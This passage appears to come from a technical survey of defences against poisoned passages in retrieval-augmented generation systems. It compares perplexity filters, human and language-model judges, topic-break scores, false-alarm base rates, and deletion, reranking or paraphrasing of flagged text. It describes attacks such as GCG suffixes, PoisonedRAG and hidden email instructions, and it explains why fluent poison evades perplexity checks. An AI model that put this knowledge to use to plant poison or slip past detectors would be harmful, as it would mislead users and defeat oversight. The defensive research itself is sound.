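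Alon and Kamfonas gave the two numbers, GPT-2 perplexity and length in tokens, to LightGBM, a program that builds a classifier from many small decision trees. They trained it on half of the adversarial prompts and 70 per cent of the ordinary ones, and set aside a quarter and 15 per cent for the final test. To compare it with plain perplexity thresholds they used the F2 score, which counts a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm:

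$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}$$

Here *TP* is the number of attacks caught, *FN* the number missed and *FP* the number of false alarms.

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test, a miss rate of 1.1 per cent, but missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which read like ordinary text. According to the paper's text, every miss was a human-written jailbreak, but its table lists four others.

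Alon and Kamfonas show the false alarms among ordinary prompts only in a chart, but the F2 scores imply the number. With 355 attacks caught and four missed, exactly one false alarm in about 26,000 ordinary prompts gives both the F2 score of 99.1 per cent and the score of 94.2 per cent once the 23 human-written misses are added. By the same formula, the threshold of 400 caused at most about 270 false alarms, or 1 per cent. That percentage is low, but 270 false alarms would be almost as many as the attacks in the test.

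The result is probably too optimistic. All the GCG prompts came from one attack with one suffix length, so the classifier may have learned that length. Each request also had about 20 suffixes. Unless Alon and Kamfonas kept all the prompts for a request together when they split the data, the training set contained prompts that differed from test prompts only in their suffixes.

Length helped by removing false alarms on very short texts. This benefit may not extend to retrieved passages either, because most collections contain few passages of one or two words. Length would help more in a collection like Quora, where the average document has eleven words.

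If 3 nats per token is normal, a text's total excess surprise is its average surprise per token minus 3, multiplied by the number of tokens.

| Invented text | Tokens | Average surprise | Perplexity | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmless reply | 4 | 8.0 | 2,981 | 20 |
| 20-token string, 20 tokens of prose | 40 | 6.0 | 403 | 120 |
| 20-token string, 180 tokens of prose | 200 | 3.6 | 37 | 120 |
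| Clean technical passage | 200 | 3.8 | 45 | 160 |

The harmless reply has by far the highest perplexity but the lowest total excess, so a detector that accounts for length won't flag it. The adversarial string adds the same 120 nats however much prose surrounds it. But the clean technical passage has an even higher total, because a slight excess on each of 200 tokens adds up. In long passages, the detector therefore also has to check whether the excess is spread out or concentrated in one place.

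The running sum of Alshaalan and Rodrigues addresses this, because it depends much more on the length of the odd stretch than on the length of the passage. Any such detector also has less to add up or average when the string is shorter. Jain and colleagues found that their windowed filter caught shorter strings less often and its success depended heavily on the lengths of both the string and the window.

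Including length among a trained detector's inputs can also make it less accurate. Kumar and Sahaym's own neural network, which used passage length, missed none of the poisoned medical passages when they were shorter than the clean ones, but missed 98.6 per cent when they were as long as the clean ones. Removing length from its inputs reduced that to 20.4 per cent and raised the AUC from 0.89 to 0.99. The network had learned to associate short passages with poisoning, so it treated normal length as evidence that a passage was clean. The effect also depends on the model, since a classifier built from decision trees that still used length missed none of the poisoned passages of normal length.

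A defender can avoid this risk by setting separate perplexity thresholds for short and long passages, without treating length itself as evidence for or against poisoning.

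## Coherence as people and language models judge it

A passage has *semantic coherence* if its sentences make sense and belong together. A program can compute perplexity and length without interpreting what a passage means. A person who reads "marlow opens clockish pool sundays ]] whichever time lane marlow dip" can tell that something is wrong without either number, because the text isn't coherent.

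Coherent text usually has low perplexity, but not always, and incoherent text can have low perplexity too. Here are two invented examples:

> The pool is one of the best of the pool. The best of the pool is one of the best, and the pool is one of the best of the best.

> Sodium dichloroisocyanurate releases hypochlorous acid in water and leaves cyanuric acid, which slows the loss of chlorine in sunlight.

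Nearly every word in the first text is likely given the few before it, so the perplexity should be low even though the text has no real content. The second text is correct, and clear to anyone who looks after a pool, but its chemical names would probably give it a much higher perplexity under GPT-2. A perplexity filter might therefore pass the first and flag the second, while a reader who knew the subject would do the opposite.

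Attacks can produce incoherent text with low perplexity. Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues describe their own planted passages as nonsensical but hard to detect with perplexity, and *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) includes examples of low-perplexity text that is plainly gibberish.

A false sentence can be coherent, as "The Marlow Street pool opens at 6 a.m. on Sundays" is in the invented case. A coherence check, like a perplexity check, can therefore find the adversarial string but not the false claim next to it.

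### What human readers notice

In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) asked ten annotators with research experience in natural language processing to read 600 documents in random order. The set contained 150 clean documents and 150 from each of three attacks: the attack by Zhong and colleagues, PoisonedRAG, and an attack that aims for readable text. The annotators rated each document from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence, apparent plausibility (whether it looks factual, not whether it is true) and suspiciousness. Qian combined the ratings for each document and counted it as flagged if its combined suspiciousness rating was 4 or more.

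| Average rating | Clean documents | Attack by Zhong and colleagues | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 4.52 | 1.87 | 2.83 |
| Coherence | 4.41 | 2.14 | 2.96 |
| Plausibility | 4.38 | 2.31 | 3.12 |
| Suspiciousness | 1.42 | 4.24 | 3.58 |
| **Share flagged** | 7.3% | 83.3% | 56.7% |

The annotators missed 16.7 per cent of the documents from the first attack and 43.3 per cent of those from PoisonedRAG. Their false-positive rate of 7.3 per cent comes from only 11 clean documents, so sampling error alone could put the true rate between about 4 and 13 per cent.

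Garbled text doesn't always look like tampering, which may explain why 25 of the 150 documents from Zhong and colleagues' attack escaped detection even though they scored very badly for fluency. A reader who takes such text for a failed scan or a poor machine translation might give it 1 for fluency and only 3 for suspiciousness.

The PoisonedRAG scores are consistent with passages that are part nonsense and part prose. The prose seems to make the whole passage look less suspicious, much as it lowers the passage's perplexity. The average suspiciousness of 3.58 is just below the cut-off of 4, so many of these documents probably scored close to it. A slightly lower cut-off might have caught many more of them, but it would also have wrongly flagged more clean documents.

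Qian measured how far the annotators agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between annotators who rated the same document, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled at random. Alpha was 0.74, so the annotators disagreed about a quarter as much as chance would predict. That is good agreement, but the mix of documents made it easier to reach. Annotators easily agree that a clean article is coherent and a jumble is not, so a set with plenty of both will have a high alpha even if they disagree about borderline cases.

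Qian doesn't print the annotators' instructions, so it isn't clear whether the annotators knew that some documents came from attacks. But a question about suspiciousness suggests that there is something to find, and three out of four documents came from an attack. Someone reading the same passages for another purpose, in a collection where nearly everything is clean, would probably notice less.

### Who gets to see the passage

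Most people who use a RAG system never see the retrieved text. Someone who asks when the Marlow Street pool opens gets a fluent sentence giving the time as 6 a.m. The adversarial suffix doesn't appear in it, because the model writes the answer in its own words. Some assistants link to their sources, so a user could find the suffix there, but only if they decided to check an answer that looks fine. The annotators' flag rates are therefore poor evidence of how well users can protect themselves.

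These results are more relevant to moderators, who read text before or soon after it enters a collection. Qian also ran a small test with three volunteers who had edited Wikipedia. They read 150 passages laid out as Wikipedia paragraphs and judged whether each would survive the first review of a new page. They expected 12 per cent of the passages from Zhong and colleagues' attack to survive, and 34 per cent of those from PoisonedRAG. Both figures are slightly below the ten annotators' miss rates.

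However, all 150 passages came from attacks. A volunteer who rejected everything would have got a perfect score, and the test can't measure how many clean pages the three volunteers would have rejected. Qian also points out that the test leaves out account creation, edit history, the rest of the page and later checks by other editors. Some of these would help a real moderator, since a new account with no other edits is suspicious regardless of the text.

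Many collections have no moderator, because a program copies in web pages, emails or shared files as they appear. People also could not easily read all of an existing collection. At ten seconds per passage, one person would need about 7,400 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work, to read the 2.68 million passages of Natural Questions. It makes more sense for people to review passages that a program has flagged.

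### Language models as judges

A language model can read far more passages than a person can. The defender writes a prompt that describes what to look for, adds the passage and asks for a verdict. Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. Their prompt asks whether a document contains adversarial content designed to manipulate a RAG system, and it lists these signs:

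- explicit commands, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions
- unusual formatting, excessive repetition or garbled content
- content that seems deliberately misleading or contradictory
- patterns that suggest someone generated the text to exploit the system

The model must give a two- or three-sentence reason and a yes-or-no label. The prompt covers more than coherence, but its phrase "garbled content" describes the output of a token search well.

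Chen and colleagues ran the test on BioASQ, a collection of biomedical literature.

| Attack | Poisoned documents caught | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted from Zhong and colleagues | 86.4% | 0% |

They report a precision of 100 per cent, which means that every document the model flagged was poisoned. They ran 1,000 trials per attack, and the accuracy figures imply equal numbers of clean and poisoned documents. So the model apparently flagged none of 1,000 clean documents, in which case its true false-positive rate on this collection is unlikely to be above about 0.3 per cent.

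The perfect score against GCG has limited practical value because, on BioASQ, the retriever never put a GCG document in its top five, so none would have reached a check run after retrieval. Each GCG document in this experiment consisted entirely of the optimised string. The documents adapted from Zhong and colleagues reached the top five in 66 per cent of trials, so the 86.4 per cent figure for them is more useful. These documents must also have kept some readable content, since the system gave the attacker's answer more than a third of the time when the retriever returned one, which it could hardly have done from pure gibberish.

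The clean documents were also easy to classify, because biomedical literature is mostly edited prose in complete sentences. A company's files might include scanned letters, error logs and tables that have lost their columns, which could all match "unusual formatting" or "garbled content". A defender should expect some false alarms on such files and would need to measure them.

#### Longer documents

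A language model may also overlook nonsense when a lot of good text surrounds it. In another test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini seven poisoned documents at a time, each from a different attack, and asked it to rank them from most (1) to least (7) suspicious. Random ranking would give each attack an average of 4. GCG averaged between 1.6 and 1.9 in every set. The attack adapted from Zhong and colleagues did not always stand out so clearly.

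| Collection | Average length of clean documents, characters | Average rank, attack on one fact | Average rank, attack on a whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 1,484 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 3,973 | 3.15 | 3.11 |
| TiEBe (news events) | 8,295 | 3.10 | 4.54 |

In the longest documents, the model ranked this attack as less suspicious than average when the attack targeted the whole document. Length may not be the only reason, since the collections also differ in subject and style. The ranks also compare poisoned documents only with one another, so they don't show how many a yes-or-no judge would miss. Still, the pattern resembles the dilution that weakens whole-passage perplexity. A defender can limit this dilution by giving the judge short chunks instead of whole documents.

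#### Gibberish with low perplexity

Language models have a clear advantage over perplexity when the gibberish consists of predictable words. One example from Zhang and colleagues has a readable opening followed by 28 words, 11 of which are "Xbox".

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to score passages of this kind for readability from 0 to 5 and rejected any that scored below 2. They chose that cut-off because 97 per cent of MS MARCO documents score 2 or more. The readability filter caught 81.8 per cent of the gibberish aimed at RAG systems, while a perplexity filter based on Qwen3-8B caught 40.0 per cent. A third detector, based on how much perplexity varies within a text, caught almost nothing.

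The comparison slightly favours GPT-4o. The perplexity threshold was the 99th percentile of real documents, so that filter could reject only 1 per cent of them, against 3 per cent for the readability filter. This probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 40 points. The sample is a bigger concern. The main attack experiment used ten target words with three documents for each, so if the filter test used the same documents, it covered only 30. The 81.8 per cent figure doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 30, so the two filters may not have scored exactly the same set.

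The readability filter did less well on gibberish aimed at chat models. It caught 45 per cent of the jailbreak prompts and 60 per cent of the prompts meant to get past a safety classifier. The perplexity filter caught none of the prompts in either group.

#### Whose scale to use

People and language models can agree on which texts are worse but disagree on how bad they are. Zhang and colleagues generated texts from 20 starting prompts at seven levels of readability, and had GPT-4o and three college students score them from 0 to 5.

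| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, average | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.80 | 3.55 |
| Students, average | 1.55 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 3.32 | 3.92 | 4.18 | 4.22 |

Both sets of scores rise at every step, but the students were more lenient throughout. GPT-4o's cut-off of 2 falls between levels 4 and 5, where the students' averages were 3.32 and 3.92. The students' averages were below 2 only at the two worst levels. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, which told the students to ignore whether a text was complete. GPT-4o may have given lower scores to texts that stopped in the middle of a sentence.

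The students were also asked only to rate how easy the texts were to read, with no mention of tampering. Their leniency fits the suspicion that people who aren't looking for an attack will tolerate a lot of bad writing. A cut-off taken from human ratings could therefore reject far too many passages, so it is safer for a defender to set it on clean passages scored by the same model with the same prompt.

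#### Cost and exposure

A language-model judge needs much more computation than GPT-2, so a defender could send it only the passages that a lighter check flags, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues did with LLaMA Guard. But if that check is perplexity, the judge would never receive gibberish with low perplexity, the kind of text for which it is most useful. Some of this gibberish would reach the judge if the defender also sent passages flagged by a repetition test, or a random sample of those that passed the perplexity check.

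The judge also reads text that an attacker wrote, which may influence the verdict just as it can influence an answer. Both human readers and language models miss far more planted passages when the passages are fluent.

### Looking for a break in topic

Asking a language model for an overall verdict is an expensive way to find out whether the parts of a passage belong together. A more direct test would split the passage into two parts, $T_1$ and $T_2$, turn each into a vector with an embedding model $f$, and measure how far apart they point:

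$$B(T) = 1 - \cos\big(f(T_1),\, f(T_2)\big)$$

A score near zero means the two parts are about similar things, and a high score suggests that the ending doesn't belong with the beginning.

*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes a detector with a related check on the two halves of each document. It uses natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. This finds contradictions, not changes of subject. A jumble of swimming words doesn't contradict a sentence about opening hours, and neither would a recipe for soup. The detector combines the check with four other signals:

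- phrases that try to override instructions or that mark a contradiction
- too many capitals or suspicious repetition
- contradictions between documents
- vectors that lie far from those of the other retrieved documents

An overall accuracy for such a detector wouldn't show how much the comparison of halves contributes.

Other tests that sound similar measure something else. Cheng and colleagues also split each passage in two, but they compare how predictable the halves are, so two fluent halves on unrelated subjects would pass. *Semantic drift*, one of five detection methods in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), is the distance between a document's vector and the average vector of the whole collection:

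$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{e}_x,\, \bar{\mathbf{e}}_C)$$

$\mathbf{e}_x$ is the document's vector and $\bar{\mathbf{e}}_C$ is the average. The score measures how unusual a document is for the collection, not whether its own parts fit together. If a town's collection is mostly planning notices, the pool's genuine page might score as high as the poisoned one.

The topic-break score *B* may miss strings aimed at a retriever. The attacker's search moves the passage's vector towards the question, and the false claim is usually about the same question. If the defender computes *B* with the retriever that the attacker used, the string and the claim may look closely related even if the string makes little sense.

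A different embedding model may do better if the string's effect transfers poorly to it. Zhong and colleagues found that passages built for one retriever almost never worked on another. But the documents that Chen and colleagues adapted from that attack reached the top five on BioASQ in 66 per cent of trials, although the search had used a different retriever, perhaps partly because the documents also had readable content. Where the effect doesn't transfer, the string should get a much lower relevance score from the other model. In an invented example, the string and the claim might have a cosine of 0.8 with the attacked retriever (*B* = 0.2) but 0.3 with another model (*B* = 0.7). The difference would probably be smaller for real strings, because they often contain words from the question or its subject, which any embedding model would pick up.

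Strings aimed only at the answering model should be easier to find this way, since nothing in the search for them keeps them on the passage's subject. The same should be true of the passages that Pathmanathan and colleagues tested, in which added tokens pull an unrelated document towards the question.

Clean passages also change subject. The pool's page might go from opening hours to a notice about cookies, and a biography from a chemist's research to her marriage. Chunking adds more of these breaks when it joins the end of one section to the start of the next. A defender can avoid some of them by cutting documents at their headings and removing menus and notices before computing the score. To account for the rest, the defender has to set the threshold using clean chunks made in the same way. A short string will be easy to miss if the split leaves it in the same part as a longer stretch of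 prose.

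## False alarms and the rarity of poison

Text can be hard to predict for many reasons besides an attack. Language models are bad at predicting arbitrary strings, such as telephone numbers, and text unlike their training data. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) name code, web addresses and mathematics as text that a perplexity filter may wrongly flag. The table lists some kinds of hard-to-predict text that a town's collection might contain, with invented examples.

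| Kind of text | Example | Why a model predicts it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Address or reference number | Pool office, 14b Marlow St, ref. PL/7731-Q | Nothing before a digit shows which digit comes next |
| Table that has lost its columns | Lane Adult 6.40 Conc 3.10 Sauna n/a 9.20 | The numbers no longer have headings to explain them |
| Computer code | if(temp>28){alert(pumpB);} | GPT-2 learnt mostly from ordinary web pages |
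| Formula | HOCl ⇌ H⁺ + OCl⁻, pKa 7.5 | The symbols are rare in prose |
| Scanning error | Tbe p00l wiII re-0pen in Apri1 | Misread letters turn words into odd fragments |
| Mixed languages | Bitte duschen / please shower / douche obligatoire | Each change of language is a surprise |

Such texts don't always score high. A long timetable becomes predictable once a few rows have set the pattern, and a scoring model trained on plenty of code will give code lower perplexity than GPT-2 does. Ordinary prose can also score high. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) quotes a genuine film-review sentence that had high perplexity under GPT-2: "appropriately cynical social commentary aside , #9 never quite ignites".

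A few clean passages score far above the rest. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports the perplexity of 495 clean passages from Natural Questions under Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta. The mean was 29.0 and the standard deviation 101.1. Perplexity is never below 1, so for any set of scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest score must be at least

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu - 1} = 29.0 + \frac{101.1^2}{28.0} \approx 394$$

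At least one clean passage therefore scored about 394 or more. That is nearly twice the threshold of 200 that Kim and colleagues used with GPT-2, which usually gives prose a higher perplexity than Llama-2-7B does. Clean passages averaged 13.3 in HotpotQA and 20.1 in FiQA, the finance collection, so a threshold that suits one collection may be too strict for another.

### Odd form and false content

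A rule about the form of a text can reject nearly all good text of one kind. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested programs that select web pages for training language models. The FineWeb pipeline kept only 0.3 per cent of 2,000 genuine pieces of technical documentation, mainly because it requires most words to contain a letter. C4 kept 55.3 per cent of them.

False text got through much more easily. The study also examined Poison Fountain, a service that feeds web crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Three annotators checked 322 of its documents and found defects in 68 per cent. Yet its text had a median perplexity of 31, against 42 for real web text, so a perplexity filter would score the real text as more suspicious. StarCoder2, a pipeline for selecting code, kept 93.6 per cent of the service's code and 95.0 per cent of unfiltered code from real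 projects.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that surface quality is a poor indicator of correctness. The pipelines they tested were built to select useful training data, not to detect attacks. But perplexity would rank these texts the same way in a retrieval collection.

The study also shows that leftover HTML tags can hide nonsense from a perplexity filter. The tags are very predictable, so they lower the average surprise of the text around them. A program trained on old books generated incoherent pages, and 68.1 per cent of these passed the filter with their tags in place. Only 1.2 per cent passed after the researchers removed the tags. A defender should therefore extract the plain text before scoring it.

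### False alarms when nobody is attacking

In tests by Jain and colleagues, false-positive rates differed widely between scoring models. The whole-prompt filter averaged about 6 per cent, but its rate was 2.7 per cent with Falcon and 11.1 per cent with Vicuna. The windowed filter averaged about 9 per cent, but its rate was 2.5 per cent with ChatGLM and about 16 per cent with Guanaco. No filter flagged any of the harmful requests used to set its threshold, so a false-positive rate of zero on one kind of text is a poor guide to the rate on another. Jain and colleagues call losing one ordinary request in ten "untenable".

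Cheng and colleagues measured false alarms on retrieved passages with no poison in the collection.

| Collection | Whole-passage perplexity | Windowed perplexity | RAGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 19.7% | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| MS MARCO | 20.5% | 12.4% | 2.5% |
| HotpotQA | 21.7% | 8.5% | 6.3% |

Without the thresholds, the first two columns can't show how well either perplexity filter would do with a better setting. Kim and colleagues measured a small loss of retrieval quality, which suggests that filtering by whole-passage perplexity need not do this much harm. But Zou and colleagues found that a threshold low enough to catch most PoisonedRAG passages also flagged a large share of the clean collection. They name cl100k_base as their scoring model, but that is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens and gives them no probabilities, so it isn't clear what produced their scores.

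Cheng and colleagues also tested versions of Natural Questions and MS MARCO with 5,000 extra texts, which a language model had written by rewording existing ones. False alarms fell in both. On MS MARCO, the rate for whole-passage perplexity dropped from 20.5 to 13.7 per cent, and for windows from 12.4 to 4.9 per cent. A likely reason is that many of the retrieved passages were now reworded ones, since language models tend to write predictable prose. If so, perplexity filters wrongly flag human writing more often than text from a language model.

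#### Wrong flags and wrong answers

Even when a filter discarded a fifth of the clean passages, GPT-3.5 answered at least 99 per cent of the questions correctly. But Cheng and colleagues used 100 questions with short, definite answers, and GPT-3.5 may have been able to answer many of them without any passages. Discarding clean passages could do more harm with a company's own files, where the answer may appear in only one passage and the model can't have learned it in training.

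The false-positive rate is also a poor guide to how much a defence harms answer accuracy. TrustRAG, another defence in the same study, flagged 20.5 per cent of clean passages on Natural Questions, almost the same share as whole-passage perplexity. But only 74.2 per cent of answers were correct with TrustRAG, compared with 100 per cent with whole-passage perplexity. On MS MARCO, TrustRAG flagged 47.2 per cent of clean passages, yet 90.6 per cent of answers were correct.

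TrustRAG looks for groups of retrieved texts that resemble one another, but clean passages that answer the same question are often similar too. It may therefore remove the most useful passages, whereas a perplexity filter removes oddly written ones whether or not they are useful. To learn how much a filter harms answers, a defender should measure answer quality as well as the number of flagged passages, using questions that the model can't answer without retrieval.

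*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) argues for accepting a fairly high false-positive rate, because losing a few clean passages does less harm than keeping one poisoned passage. Its filter, which removes passages that attract unusually strong attention from the answering model, had an average false-positive rate of 24 per cent on retrievals without poison, and accuracy fell by 4 to 6 per cent. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen.

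### Most alarms across a collection are false

Suppose a collection contains 2,681,468 clean passages, as Natural Questions does, and 50 poisoned ones. A check that catches all 50 and flags 1 per cent of the clean passages raises about 26,800 false alarms. Only about 0.2 per cent of its alarms are right. In general, for *P* poisoned and *C* clean passages, a miss rate *m* and a false-positive rate *f*,

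$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{P(1 - m)}{P(1 - m) + Cf}$$

The result depends heavily on *f* because *C* is much larger than *P*. The next table assumes a miss rate of zero, which is optimistic for the stricter settings.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26,815 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 2,681 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 268 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 27 | 65% |

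For half the alarms to be right, the check could flag at most about one clean passage in 54,000. A test on 1,000 clean passages can't establish a rate that low. Even if the check flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, which would mean about 8,000 false alarms in this collection.

*Someone Hid It* (2026) shows that simply ranking documents by perplexity may achieve little. The attack altered one document at a time in collections of about 50,000. This raised the document's perplexity, but usually not enough to put it among the 100 highest in the collection, and never enough to make it the highest. A defender who deleted the top 100 would usually remove only clean documents, and would remove 99 clean ones even when the altered document was among them.

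Wallace and colleagues tested a similar ranking in 2020, on training data for a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They used a gradient-based search to create 50 harmful examples, which often contained broken English, and planted them among about 6,900 clean ones. They then ranked every example by perplexity under GPT-2. Someone who read the 9 per cent with the highest perplexity, or 622 examples, would have found 18 of the 50.

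That is four times as many as a random selection of the same size would contain, so the ranking helped. But 604 of the 622 examples were clean, even with poison as common as about one example in 140. In the collection of 2.68 million passages, only about one in 54,000 is poisoned. With the same error rates, a reader there would go through about 234,000 clean passages to find 18 poisoned ones.

Another of their rankings sorted the training data by how close each example's vector was to those of test reviews that the model had misclassified. The first 1,555 examples included 42 of the 50 planted ones. A defender must already know which phrase triggers the errors to use this ranking, so it suits an investigation after an attack better than routine screening.

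*Thought-Transfer* (2026), a newer test on training data, gave a worse result. Poisoned and clean samples had similar perplexities, and a threshold that caught 15 per cent of the poisoned samples also removed 18 per cent of the clean ones.

### One poisoned passage among ten

An alarm is more likely to be correct among retrieved passages than in the whole collection, because the attacker built the poisoned passage to be retrieved. Suppose a question retrieves ten passages, one of them poisoned, and a check always catches the poisoned passage but also flags 4 per cent of clean ones. The nine clean passages produce 0.36 false alarms on average for each correct one, so about 74 per cent of alarms are correct. That share is about 400 times higher than in the whole collection, even though the false-positive rate is four times as high.

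But most questions have no poisoned passage among their results. For these, the same check wrongly flags and removes an average of 0.4 good passages per question. If clean passages trigger alarms independently, about one question in three loses at least one good passage.

The overall share of alarms that are correct depends on how many questions attackers have targeted. If they have targeted one in a thousand, 1,000 questions produce one correct alarm and about 400 false ones, so the share is again 0.25 per cent. For half of all alarms to be correct, attackers would have to target about 38 per cent of questions. Published tests often target every question, so their results look much better than a working system's would.

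A perplexity filter's false alarms are also unevenly distributed, because it either always keeps a passage or always removes it, whatever the question. Most questions would be unaffected, but anyone who asked for the pool's prices might never get the price list. An average false alarm rate of 4 per cent doesn't show this. A defender could look for it by listing the clean passages that the filter removes most often.

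*ADMIT* (2025) tested perplexity detection against an attack that favours fluent text, using collections of 100 poisoned and 900 clean passages. Perplexity flagged over 60 per cent of the clean passages and under 20 per cent of the poisoned ones. Each collection therefore produced more than 540 false alarms and fewer than 20 correct ones, so less than 4 per cent of the alarms were correct, compared with 10 per cent if passages were flagged at random.

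### What to do with a flagged passage

The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the system then deletes the passage, lowers its rank, rewrites it or sends it to another check.

#### Deletion

Deletion is the simplest response, and RAGuard uses it. RAGuard can usually replace a wrongly deleted passage from its spare candidates. If it deletes all 15 passages, it retrieves a larger set, for example 30. Replacement works well when several passages contain the answer, but it can't help when the deleted passage was the only one that did.

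Deleting a passage from the collection is more drastic, since it affects every later question. A defender can hide the passage instead, so that someone can restore it after a complaint.

#### A lower rank

A system can also subtract a penalty from the retrieval score of an odd passage:

$$S'(Q, T) = S(Q, T) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; s(T) - \tau\big)$$

Here $s(T)$ is the passage's average surprise, $\tau$ is the level at which the penalty begins, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's size. This invented example uses $\tau = 5$ nats and $\lambda = 0.1$.

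| Passage | Original score | Average surprise | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passage | 0.85 | 8.0 | 0.55 |
| Pool's price list | 0.80 | 6.0 | 0.70 |
| News item about the pool | 0.60 | 3.0 | 0.60 |

The price list stays near the top, although a filter with a threshold of 5 nats would have deleted it. The poisoned passage falls to third. But if the system passes on five passages, the answering model will still get the poisoned one unless at least three more clean passages score above 0.55. Lowering a passage's rank instead of deleting it therefore does less harm to clean text but protects less against poison, especially for questions that few passages address.

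#### Rewriting

Another option is to have a language model paraphrase the flagged passage. The paraphrase should keep the meaning of clean text but lose the exact tokens that an adversarial string needs. Jain and colleagues recommend combining paraphrasing with detection, because a clean prompt flagged by mistake can then still get a good response.

Shi and colleagues tested paraphrasing on emails that contained hidden instructions to Gemini, Google's language model. Paraphrasing cut the success rate of an attack that produces unreadable strings from 84.4 per cent to zero with Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 99.4 to 0.8 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Summaries of harmless emails scored slightly higher for quality with paraphrasing than without it. But Shi and colleagues warn that their emails may not show how much paraphrasing harms complicated or detailed text, such as a price list, which becomes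 wrong if the paraphrase drops or changes one number.

Paraphrasing, like RAGMask, can remove the string but leave the false claim for the answering model to read. Even if the system rescores the paraphrase against the question, the false prose might still rank highly.

#### A second check

A second check can clear clean passages that the first wrongly flagged, provided that it makes few false alarms itself. Shi and colleagues tried two language-model checks on 1,000 spam emails without hidden instructions. When they asked Gemini itself whether the content included a prompt injection, it wrongly flagged none with Flash and 2 per cent with Pro. ShieldGemma, a model trained to detect unsafe content, wrongly flagged 82.1 and 31.1 per cent. The researchers suspect that spam resembles the content ShieldGemma learnt to flag. ShieldGemma raised no false alarms in another of their tests, on authentic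 emails.

People raise false alarms too. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), 16 annotators who knew about the possible attacks judged responses from a language model and labelled 12 per cent of the untouched responses as attacked.

Suppose the 26,815 false alarms from the earlier example go to a second check, which again catches all 50 poisoned passages.

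| Second check's false-positive rate | Clean passages still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 536 | 9% |
| 12% | 3,218 | 2% |

These figures optimistically assume that the two checks make independent mistakes. The clean passages that reach the second check are the oddest in the collection, and a garbled scan with high perplexity under GPT-2 may also confuse a human reader. The 2 per cent rate comes from a search for hidden instructions in emails, so it may not apply to passages that contain only nonsense and a false claim.

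The first check can still be useful when few of its alarms are correct. At ten seconds per passage, one person could review all 26,865 flagged passages in about 75 hours, a hundredth of the time needed for the whole collection. Two weeks of work is reasonable for a single clean-up of an important collection. Human review is much less practical when a user is waiting for results, so the second check then has to be another program.

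### The cost of scoring

A small language model can score every passage in a large collection within hours. The 2.68 million passages of Natural Questions contain roughly 280 million tokens, and a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, would therefore need about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, which takes about two hours on a graphics processor that sustains 10 trillion per second. A model with 7 billion parameters would take between four and five days.

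Checking only retrieved passages takes less computation at first. RAGuard scores 1,000 sampled passages to set its thresholds, then 15 per question. After about 179,000 questions, it would have done as much scoring as one pass over the entire collection. A small internal assistant that answers 1,000 questions a day would reach that number in six months, but a service that answers two per second would reach it in about a day.

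Shi and colleagues point out that measuring perplexity might require no extra computation, because a language model already computes token probabilities as it processes a prompt. This requires access to those probabilities, which a rented model may not provide. The scores would also depend on the text before the passage in the prompt, so they wouldn't be comparable with a threshold set on passages scored separately.

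The other responses add more delay. Paraphrasing takes another call to a language model, which must finish before the answering model can start. A classifier can run alongside the answering model, and the system can discard the answer if the classifier raises an alarm. A user with a clean question then waits hardly any longer, but the system generates a full answer for nothing each time it discards one.

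For whole-passage perplexity, a defender can avoid choosing between the two approaches by scoring each passage the first time a question retrieves it and storing the result. The system then scores each retrieved passage only once and never scores the rest.

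## When the poisoned passage is fluent

Without the jumble at the front, the Marlow Street passage is a single sentence: "Since the spring refurbishment, the Marlow Street pool has opened at 6 a.m. on Sundays." It is false, but it is short, grammatical and about one thing, and a notice of a real change would read the same way. If GPT-2 gave the true hour, "9", a probability of 0.10 and the false hour, "6", a probability of 0.08, the false sentence would have 0.22 nats more surprisal than the true one. Over 20 tokens, that would raise the perplexity by about 1 per cent, which is too little for any threshold to detect.

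Nonsense is evidence of tampering, even if bad scans and broken tables produce some of it too. Fluency is not evidence that a passage is safe. How much a pass should reassure a defender depends on the miss rate *m* and the false-positive rate *f*:

$$\text{odds of poison after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{m}{1 - f}$$

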